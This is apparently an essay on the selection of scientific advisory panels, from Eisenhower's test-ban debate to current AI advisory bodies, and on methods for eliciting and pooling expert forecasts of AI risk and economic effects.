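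Eisenhower heard the other side on 29 October, this time with Strauss present, when I. I. Rabi presented the findings of the committee that was about to become PSAC. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Rabi began with missile defense. His committee thought that the warhead of the coming Soviet long-range missile would have the same weakness as early American ones. A 100-kiloton explosion high in the atmosphere, even several miles away, would set the warhead off too early, so that it produced only a small blast. The Soviets seemed certain to discover the feature their warhead lacked if they kept testing, so Rabi wanted the government to consider stopping all tests immediately.

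Strauss questioned some of the study's assumptions and conclusions, and objected that the Soviets could always steal American secrets. Eisenhower's first objection was political, that stopping tests now would be a sudden reversal and hard to explain to the public and the allies. Rabi then told him that accepting Teller and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake. Eisenhower answered that he had seen the two men because the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the bomb program, had asked him to, and that they were eminent in their field. When he asked whether the rival groups respected each other, Rabi said only that they had known each other for twenty years or more.

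Eisenhower wanted the Atomic Energy Commission's scientists and the other scientists to meet and "resolve a common view", and to consider whether anyone could test without being caught. The following spring, Bethe's working group, which included people from both weapons laboratories, came close to what he had asked for. Its members agreed about detection but not about whether the country should stop testing. Getting the scientists together was a good idea, but Eisenhower expected too much of it, because their disagreement was partly about strategy.

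At the meeting of 26 April 1958, Secretary of State Dulles summarized the opposing positions for his outside advisers, then had Strauss, Donald Quarles of the Defense Department and James Killian each expand on them. According to the record Dulles sent to Eisenhower, Strauss called the test question a "false issue" because he saw the danger to humanity in nuclear war rather than nuclear tests. He argued that a freeze would leave the Soviets with proven warheads of up to four megatons and missiles to carry them, and the United States with no defense.

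The format also showed where the rivals agreed. When General Alfred Gruenther suggested an authoritative study to establish that test fallout was no danger to health, both Strauss and Killian pointed out that American and British scientific bodies had already done one. Non-specialists who had met the two men separately would have found it harder to tell which claims both accepted.

Teller went on lobbying in private. On 10 December 1958 he visited Strauss, who had left the Atomic Energy Commission, and Strauss recorded the conversation in his *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1958). Teller expected the test-ban negotiations in Geneva to produce an agreement that would seriously harm the United States. He said new data from the Hardtack test series showed that explosions as large as 20 kilotons could go undetected, and that the American delegation had ignored his memorandum about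 it. He was ready to speak out publicly, even though it might cost him his new job as director of Livermore, which belonged to the commission.

Strauss suggested a letter to the president instead. Teller feared that the White House staff would pass it to Killian, and that Eisenhower would never hear of it or would get "a brief and disparaging version". Strauss thought Teller was probably right, and cited what Rabi had told Eisenhower the year before. He advised Teller to send the letter through General Goodpaster, Eisenhower's aide, and encouraged him to speak frankly to Vice President Nixon, whom Teller was seeing that afternoon.

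Teller had some grounds for concern. The Hardtack data weakened the case the experts had made in Geneva, though the difficulty was more in identifying explosions than in detecting them. Sending a technical warning through the office of the man it criticized was also a poor arrangement. But Teller wanted to reach the president without Killian there to answer, and the June meeting had already shown the drawback of that. A fairer rule would have been to send dissenting letters to the president unedited within a fixed time, with any PSAC reply attached.

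### Did the scientists decide the outcome?

The historian Benjamin Greene (2006) argues in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* that Eisenhower strongly wanted a test ban but met continual resistance from his early scientific advisers, above all Strauss and Teller, who manipulated the debate. Eisenhower depended on his science advisers for a course of action, first on Strauss and later on Killian and his successor, George Kistiakowsky.

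The timing is consistent with the idea that new advisers changed Eisenhower's policy. In mid-1957, with Strauss and Teller advising him, he kept testing. He made Killian his science adviser that November, and by the following August he was offering to suspend tests. But during those months the Soviet Union had also launched Sputnik and, in March 1958, announced a halt to its own tests. Eisenhower also chose Killian, and a president already leaning toward a policy may choose advisers who agree.

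A reviewer in *Technology and Culture* expected Greene's conclusions to be controversial, partly because of what they imply about Eisenhower's control over his administration. If he wanted a ban so much, it is unclear why he didn't overrule the men who opposed it. The October memorandum suggests that he had his own reasons to hesitate. He brought up the allies and public opinion himself, and insisted that the secretary of state study the proposal. He also didn't need Rabi to explain the main argument for a ban, since he recalled having often said that a country that was ahead should agree to stop and freeze its advantage.

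Greene is probably right that the advisers mattered a great deal, but they may have mattered most by making a halt to testing easier to defend. Before November 1957, a president who wanted to stop testing would have had to contradict nearly every weapons expert he regularly heard from, but afterward he could cite scientists of equal standing. That explains why the change of advisers came before the change of policy, without implying that the advisers controlled Eisenhower. It doesn't explain why the talks failed to produce a full ban, which also depended on the Soviets and on inspection.

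Teller accused the other side of being partisan too. He told Strauss that Rabi, Bethe and the physicist Robert Bacher, whom he called the prime movers of the test suspension, had bitterly opposed the hydrogen bomb, and that their advice had been "invariably wrong". Rabi and Bethe had opposed it at first. Governments can reasonably look at an adviser's record, but opposing a weapon is largely a value judgment, so it can't be scored like a failed prediction. Eisenhower agreed with Teller about the hydrogen bomb, thinking that delay could have been fatal, but he still wanted to hear Rabi's committee on testing.

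PSAC's first members were not all test-ban supporters either. They included Herbert York, Teller's predecessor as director of Livermore. But by April 1958 the committee had a policy, which Killian was defending to Dulles. From then on PSAC was independent of the weapons agencies but not neutral between them and their critics. Officials who wanted a neutral account of the evidence would have done better to rely on the parts of the Bethe report that its mixed panel had accepted.

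### Who picks the AI panels

Governments have divided the power to choose experts differently in each of the new international bodies. For the International AI Safety Report, countries and international organizations nominate an advisory panel, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has final authority over the text. Governments can give their views, but no single government can block a finding. However, the report's credibility depends heavily on Bengio. He has warned publicly for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and a skeptic could complain about him much as Teller complained about Bethe. He can best answer such a complaint by choosing writers who disagree with him.

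The Secretary-General recommended the members of the United Nations panel and the General Assembly appointed them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The forty members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after reviews by three UN bodies. Newsday reported that the vote in February 2026 was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

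The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine was worried about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Ukraine's complaint shows the weakness of approving members as a single list, since a country can't reject one member without withholding support from the other 39. The American vote may do more harm, because most of the leading AI companies are American and the panel has to persuade them to share information without their government's backing.

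The European Union has the strictest rule on conflicts of interest. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the European Commission's scientific panel from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any other interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The ban on jobs and contracts applies only during the two-year term, so a researcher could leave a company one month and join the panel the next. The public would then have to judge from the declaration whether past loyalties or remaining shares mattered.

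Nationality also limits whom the Commission can choose for the sixty seats. It must appoint at least one and at most three people from each of the 27 member states and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. If every country gets at least one member, those first appointments fill half the seats. At least four-fifths of the members must be citizens of these countries, which leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else, including nearly all American, British, Canadian and Chinese specialists. There is good reason for a panel that helps enforce European law to be mostly European, but the quota and the ban on company ties together exclude a large share of the people who have built frontier models.

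### Who advises the American president on AI

President Donald Trump's closest counterpart to PSAC is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST. He named its first thirteen members in March 2026. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* reports that at least nine were billionaires and that all were leading technology executives except John Martinis, a quantum physicist and Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Under Joe Biden, 19 of PCAST's 28 members were academic researchers, and in Trump's first term seven of thirteen were academics.

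Many of the members have a direct stake in the AI industry's growth. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists them with their companies. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and Sergey Brin co-founded Google, both of which develop frontier models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD sell the chips. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz come from Oracle, which rents out computing power, and Michael Dell's company makes servers. Marc Andreessen invests in technology start-ups, and two other members run nuclear energy companies, which could supply data centers. R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026) counts all thirteen members as having a financial interest in AI growth and puts the combined wealth of the richest five at $874 billion.

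The White House has a case for these choices. Executives know what the industry can build, what it costs and where the shortages are, and a president who wouldn't read a professor's report may take their calls. PCAST also has no formal decision-making power, and staff at a federally funded research center prepare most of its reports. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the members as the nation's "foremost luminaries" in science and technology, but Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the council rife with conflicts of interest, according to R&D World.

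Even within the industry, companies do not have equal access. Trump left Elon Musk, who owns the developer of the Grok models, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, off the first list of council members, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*. Nobody from Anthropic was on that list either. Google and Meta had representatives on the council, unlike some of their main competitors, though OpenAI had an indirect connection through Oracle, its partner in the data-center venture Stargate.

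PCAST has had an important job to do on AI since October 2026, when Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). None of the force's four leaders is an AI researcher. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The other three are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm.

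At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is building a system through which the labs will warn the government of breaches and other problems. The government will depend on the companies for many of its facts and much of its outside advice.

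The US government has its own testing center, in the Commerce Department, but it is weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was out within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the center has stopped publishing its research. According to two unnamed former officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will now shape the findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't check whether politics is shaping the findings while they stay unpublished.

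All this advice used to come together in one office. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had coordinated the departments working on AI for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, and the task force was to report to her and the president. Trump replaced her with Stephen Miller on 6 November (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026, *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller*). Several channels of advice can work well if someone is responsible for comparing them. But if that responsibility belongs to one aide rather than a standing office, it can end suddenly when that aide is replaced, as happened here three weeks into a 120-day review.

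### Do you have to work for a lab to understand its models?

After Anthropic unveiled a model with unusual hacking abilities in April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, called for a White House working group "led by impartial experts". But the people who know frontier models best often work for the companies that make them, so they may not be impartial.

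This is truer of some questions than of others. Outsiders with good access can test what a finished model does. Only the lab's staff know how they trained it, what their next model can already do, and how much AI is speeding up their research. But a lab's engineers have no special knowledge of whether terrorists could turn a model's instructions into a working pathogen, or how a rival government would react to a licensing law. If a panel treats model builders as authorities on all of these questions, it accepts their conflicts of interest even where their expertise adds little.

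Job titles also matter. Taylor points out that earlier industry members of PCAST were usually chief technology officers or heads of research, while the current ones are mostly chief executives. A chief executive has a larger financial stake than a research director and usually knows less about how the models work. The 2026 council therefore has most of the conflict of interest that insiders bring, but less of the technical knowledge. Exceptions include Su, who has a doctorate in electrical engineering, and Brin, who came out of retirement to work on Google's AI.

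Medicine has better evidence on how much financial ties matter. In 2014 the economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a study of nearly 1,400 members of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug advisory committees. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote in its favor, while those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Rival interests may therefore partly cancel out on a panel that compares one company's AI model with another's. They are less likely to do so when the question is whether to slow or license the whole industry, because the competitors' interests then largely coincide.

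A mixed panel can include some industry insiders without letting them control it. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists a senior Google executive as vice chair and a co-founder of Anthropic as a member, alongside professors, a trade-union technology specialist and the head of a research institute that studies technology's effects on society. This mix doesn't show that the committee's advice was good, but it meant the members from companies had colleagues who could challenge them.

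A panel can also treat insiders as witnesses. Three members of the EU panel can ask its chair to arrange a hearing with companies and other interested parties, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A member leading one of the panel's tasks, with the support of a third of the panel, can also ask the Commission to demand information from a model's provider. The AI Office may refuse to pass the request on, but the panel doesn't depend entirely on what companies volunteer. One disadvantage of witnesses is that they answer the questions the panel thought of, whereas a member from inside a lab might point out that the panel was asking the wrong ones. Former employees who no longer hold shares are probably the best choice for such members, if the panel can find enough of them.

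### Signs that the choice of members has decided the answer

Officials often receive a report without having watched anyone choose the panel. They can still look for signs that the choice settled the conclusion:

- Every member would gain from the same answer. If four in five qualified experts had a stake in the industry's growth, a random draw of thirteen would consist entirely of such people only about one time in eighteen.
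- The panel's instructions assume the conclusion. Michael Kratsios, a co-chair of PCAST, said it would focus partly on "how to best ensure the U.S. continues to lead". Members with that brief can study risks, but they will find it awkward to recommend slowing down.
- The panel lacks a field that it needs. PCAST's first thirteen members included no biologist, and the task force has asked for a report that covers biosecurity. Trump could name up to eleven more members, so this would be easy to fix.
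- Anyone who had read the members' earlier statements could have written the main finding before the first meeting.
- Critics can only submit evidence through the people they are criticizing, as Teller feared he would have to.
- The official who commissioned the work can keep an unwelcome report from coming out.

A panel with several of these faults may still be right, and discarding its report would waste any sound work in it. The official can send the draft to two or three respected specialists who were left off the panel, ask them to mark the first statement they think is false, and require the panel to reply in writing. If the specialists find no false statement but still reject the recommendation, the disagreement is probably about values, and choosing different experts would not have settled it.

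## Putting numbers on the range of expert opinion

Every member of a panel may agree that a disaster is "possible", even if one puts the chance at one in five and another at one in a thousand. Expert elicitation reveals such differences by requiring each expert to estimate the probability.

### Asking the question

An elicitation starts with a definition of the event and a date by which it must happen. These can change the answer more than the choice of experts does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group the institute has surveyed regularly since 2025. One question was about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. For the period to 2030, the median expert put the probability at 0.08 percent if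 AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sounds far more alarming. Its 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But according to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the study counted any loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so the same expert could give both answers without contradicting herself.

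A survey's designers must also ask for each expert's own view. In its first LEAP survey, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 20 percent for a scenario that she thought would not happen. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

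Once the adviser has chosen the experts, they should answer alone and in writing, because a confident or senior colleague who speaks first will sway the others. For a quantity such as economic growth, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, often the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The experts then see one another's answers and reasons, usually without names, and answer again.

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method for the Air Force in the early 1950s. Over several rounds, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven specialists how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American munitions production. The first answers differed by a factor of about a hundred, and the last by a factor of two or three. Some of this convergence was real learning, since the specialists had overlooked different things. But people also move toward the middle because they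 dislike standing out, and nobody could check which number was right. An adviser should therefore report both the first and last rounds, with the whole spread of answers and the main reasons for the high and low ones.

### Rewarding accuracy or preserving the range

Some experts are better judges than others, so an adviser may not want to count them all equally. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, worked out a way to weight them by performance. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers ten or more test questions from the same field, to which the organizers know the answers or soon will. For each one the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Then

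weight = calibration × information,

except that an expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all.

Calibration measures whether the expert's stated chances hold up. In the long run, 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the low values, 45 percent between low and middle, 45 percent between middle and high, and 5 percent above the high values. If *pᵢ* are these expected shares and *sᵢ* are the actual ones, the gap between them is

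*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. For *N* questions, it is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*N* × *I*.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below her low value, four fall in the lower middle interval, five fall in the upper middle interval, and none falls above her high value. Her score is about 0.68. The second expert is overconfident. Three true answers fall below his low values, three fall above his high values, and four fall in between. His score is about 0.002, so with a cutoff of 0.05 his answers would get no weight. The information score rewards narrow ranges, which stops an expert from doing well by giving very wide ones.

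Cooke and his colleagues have reviewed several dozen such studies and found that performance weights usually beat a simple average on test questions they had held back. But the method needs test questions that resemble the real one. An organizer can test volcanologists on past eruptions, but there are no past AI catastrophes on which to test computer scientists.

American nuclear regulators had a similar problem with earthquakes, because strong ones are too rare in the eastern United States to test how well specialists predict them. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the earthquake hazard at eastern nuclear plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Electric Power Research Institute did the same for the utilities and got very different results. The commission, the institute and the Department of Energy then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee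 (SSHAC) under the physicist Robert Budnitz. Its 1997 report concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

The more demanding versions of the SSHAC procedure separate two jobs that experts usually do at once. Proponents argue for their own models at workshops and answer criticism. Evaluators must consider every model, including those they dislike, and weight each one by how well the evidence supports it. A peer-review panel observes the process from the start. The result is meant to cover the "center, body, and range" of the interpretations that informed specialists could defend, including any that nobody at the workshops holds.

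Under Cooke's method, an eminent scientist who did badly on the test would lose his influence. SSHAC evaluators would keep his model, perhaps with a small weight, as long as it was defensible. The SSHAC approach suits AI risk better because there is so little to test experts on. However, someone still has to decide which views are defensible, and the largest SSHAC studies take years, so any AI models the evaluators had examined would be long out of date by the end.

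### One number from two camps

Officials often want a single figure, and there are two common ways to produce one. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*)/*n*.

The geometric mean of odds takes an extra step. The adviser first converts each probability into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 20 percent becomes 0.25. Then

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *oₙ*)^(1/*n*),

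and the pooled probability is the pooled odds divided by one plus the pooled odds.

If the experts roughly agree, the adviser's choice of rule hardly matters. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) asked four members about the chance of dangerous events missing from its list of possible precursors to an existential catastrophe. They answered 30, 20, 20 and 15 percent. The group used a third rule, the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, and got 21 percent. The other two rules also give 21 percent.

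The choice of averaging method matters a great deal when experts fall into two camps. Suppose half of a panel puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the other half at 20 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 10 percent. The odds are 0.001 and 0.25, and their geometric mean is 0.0158, which gives a probability of about 1.6 percent, but nobody on the panel believes either average.

The choice between them can decide a policy. For example, a safeguard that would eliminate the risk at a cost equal to 5 percent of the damage the catastrophe would do is worth buying if the risk is 10 percent, but not if it is 1.6 percent.

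The arithmetic mean suits an official who thinks one of the camps is right but has no idea which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent, which averages to about 10 percent. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all the experts are making noisy estimates of the same thing from different pieces of evidence, but it gives great influence to whoever is most dismissive. If the skeptics said 0.001 percent instead of 0.1, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10 percent, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.16 percent. For a deep dispute about a catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is usually safer, though an official should see the two camps' numbers before any average.

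A median can mislead when a panel is split into two camps. If 51 of 101 people say 20 percent and the other 50 say 0.1 percent, the median is 20 percent. If one person then switches from 20 to 0.1 percent, the median falls two-hundredfold, to 0.1 percent. An official who hears only the median also won't learn that about half the panel strongly disagrees with it. When opinion forms two clusters, the adviser should report each cluster's size, typical answer and reasons.

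### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to measure the views of the two camps is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology. They made forecasts alone at first, then in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, and finally in mixed teams. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say about the long-run questions.

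The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 percent and about 2 percent. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9 percent.

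The organizers had hoped that specialist knowledge and forecasting skill would lead people to a shared answer, but the blog essay *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the groups did not converge. The skeptics and worried experts in the institute's smaller exercise the next year did not converge either.

By mid-2025 there were known answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the AI results are embarrassing for both groups:

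| AI result | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four AI results give officials only limited grounds for believing the AI experts about extinction too, since the same rapid progress in language models lay behind all of them. Across all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, the specialists more so. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50.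 The specialists may have expected faster technological progress in general, which made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate.

The check was also a rough test of Cooke's idea. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so it gave officials little reason to prefer one view of the long-run danger over another. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so pooling is useful even where singling out the most accurate forecasters is not.

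### What the expert panel expects now

The tournament's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate ChatGPT. LEAP is more current. It surveys AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and is due to run for three years, so the institute can ask the same people the same question again. The institute first did so in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

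Many of its questions depend on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute asked about dangers in May and June 2026. It turned to benefits in June and July, with results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert's answers included:

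| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

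The institute describes the increase in catastrophic risk as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Slowing AI down might not reduce the risk by as much as the table suggests, because a world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between governments.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster put the chance higher, at 70 percent, and the median member of the public put it at only 35 percent. An official planning for emergencies can act on such a forecast without first deciding who is right about extinction.

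### Where economists disagree

A wide range of forecasts can mean that experts disagree with each other or that each of them is unsure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a large survey about the American economy. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026, spending eight hours on average. They gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast what would happen to the economy both overall and in each of the three cases.

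On average the economists put the chance of slow progress at 38.6 percent, moderate at 47.4 percent and rapid at 14 percent. Their median forecast for economic growth in the years to 2030 was 2.5 percent a year, rising to 3.3 percent if progress was rapid. The researchers then divided up the total variance in the economists' forecasts, using the rule that

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages.

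They split each part again, into the economists' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. For growth in the years to 2030 the shares were:

| | Own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. The economists also disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 20 percent or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7 percent or less. But they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so that 13-point gap changes a growth forecast by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario differed much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

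This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about the economic future mainly because they disagree about AI. The result is persuasive for this group of economists, but several choices in the study favored it. The calculation merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which was more likely counted as disagreement within a scenario. Two people could also imagine different machines when they read the description of rapid progress. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent when they combined the forecasts, which reduced the influence of anyone who expects AI to transform the economy.

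The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites the study. In a footnote, the panel says the debate is about how labor markets absorb AI rather than whether AI advances, which goes too far, given how much the economists' scenario probabilities varied. The main text also mistakenly gives 1.2 percent a year as AI's contribution to total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. In the study, and in the panel's own footnote, 1.2 percent is the forecast for all productivity growth. The rate in 2025 was already 0.97 percent, so the economists expected an increase of only about 0.2 percentage points. Even a careful panel can misreport a number when summarizing it, so an adviser should always check the question the forecasters were originally asked.

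For an official, the large share of variance that comes from each economist's own uncertainty matters more than the scenarios. If that share is four-fifths, finding the best economist would not make the future much clearer. Disagreement sometimes accounts for more of the variance, though. It made up about 40 percent in forecasts of the share of adults who will be in the labor force in 2050, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributed roughly half the variation in its forecasts to disagreement.

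In the labor forecasts, too, the median can hide the risk of a more extreme outcome. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55 percent of adults to be in the labor force in 2050, down from 62 percent now. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, they found about a one-in-seven chance that the figure would be below 45 percent. A government that planned only for the median would be unprepared if tens of millions more people left work.

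### Are such numbers worth having?

Critics object first that nobody has a track record of predicting unprecedented events. Superforecasters earned their name on questions about politics and world affairs that resolved within a year or so. Forecasting in general has a respectable record, but no analysis of that record can include human extinction. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts that broadly matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

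AI forecasters do not remove this objection, although they now do about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers still have to learn how far this success extends to less ordinary questions, including conditional ones such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Most questions that officials ask about AI policy are conditional.

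The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3 percent, completed the survey. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but not for whatever makes a person willing to spend eight hours thinking about AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, those who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher numbers. They may have learned something others had missed, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

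Precise figures can also be misleading. A probability of 0.38 percent looks like a measurement, but the answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an experiment described in the same survey of AI researchers, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI, and their answers were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of other rare events and their odds. Experts are probably less affected by wording, but few people have any feel for the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand.

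These are good reasons to distrust the second digit of such a forecast, and sometimes the first, but not to go back to words, which people can interpret very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts responsible, what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

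In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant about 30 percent, but Kennedy's advisers read it as encouragement.

Kent's colleagues disagreed widely, but the phrase they agreed on hid this from them as well as from their readers. If an adviser gives a number, the official can at least ask why someone else's is ten times higher. Some bodies, such as the UN's climate panel, now attach numerical ranges to the words they use for probability. An adviser can also round to the nearest one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand, which is about as precise as most estimates of catastrophic risk should be.

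Summaries need as much care as the survey itself. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the institute's blog post about one LEAP survey had lost the nuance of the full report. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the post made the company's forecasters sound too confident that AI would soon beat them. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objection is still relevant because officials are much more likely to read the post than the report.

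The most useful numbers are often comparisons. In a study of AI and biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists for the yearly risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic. The median answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain abilities. Both figures could easily be several times too high or too low. But if an expert's errors affect both answers in the same way, they largely cancel out in the ratio. A health ministry can then use the fivefold increase to decide which abilities to test for.

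## How officials and the public react to divided advice

An adviser who has the experts' estimates still has to choose how to present the spread. Suppose two experts estimate the yearly chance that a flood will severely damage a house. If both say it is between 0.5 and 2 percent, decision researchers call the situation ambiguity. If one confidently says 0.5 percent and the other confidently says 2 percent, the researchers call it conflict. The lowest and highest figures are the same in both cases, so any difference in how people respond must come from the disagreement itself.

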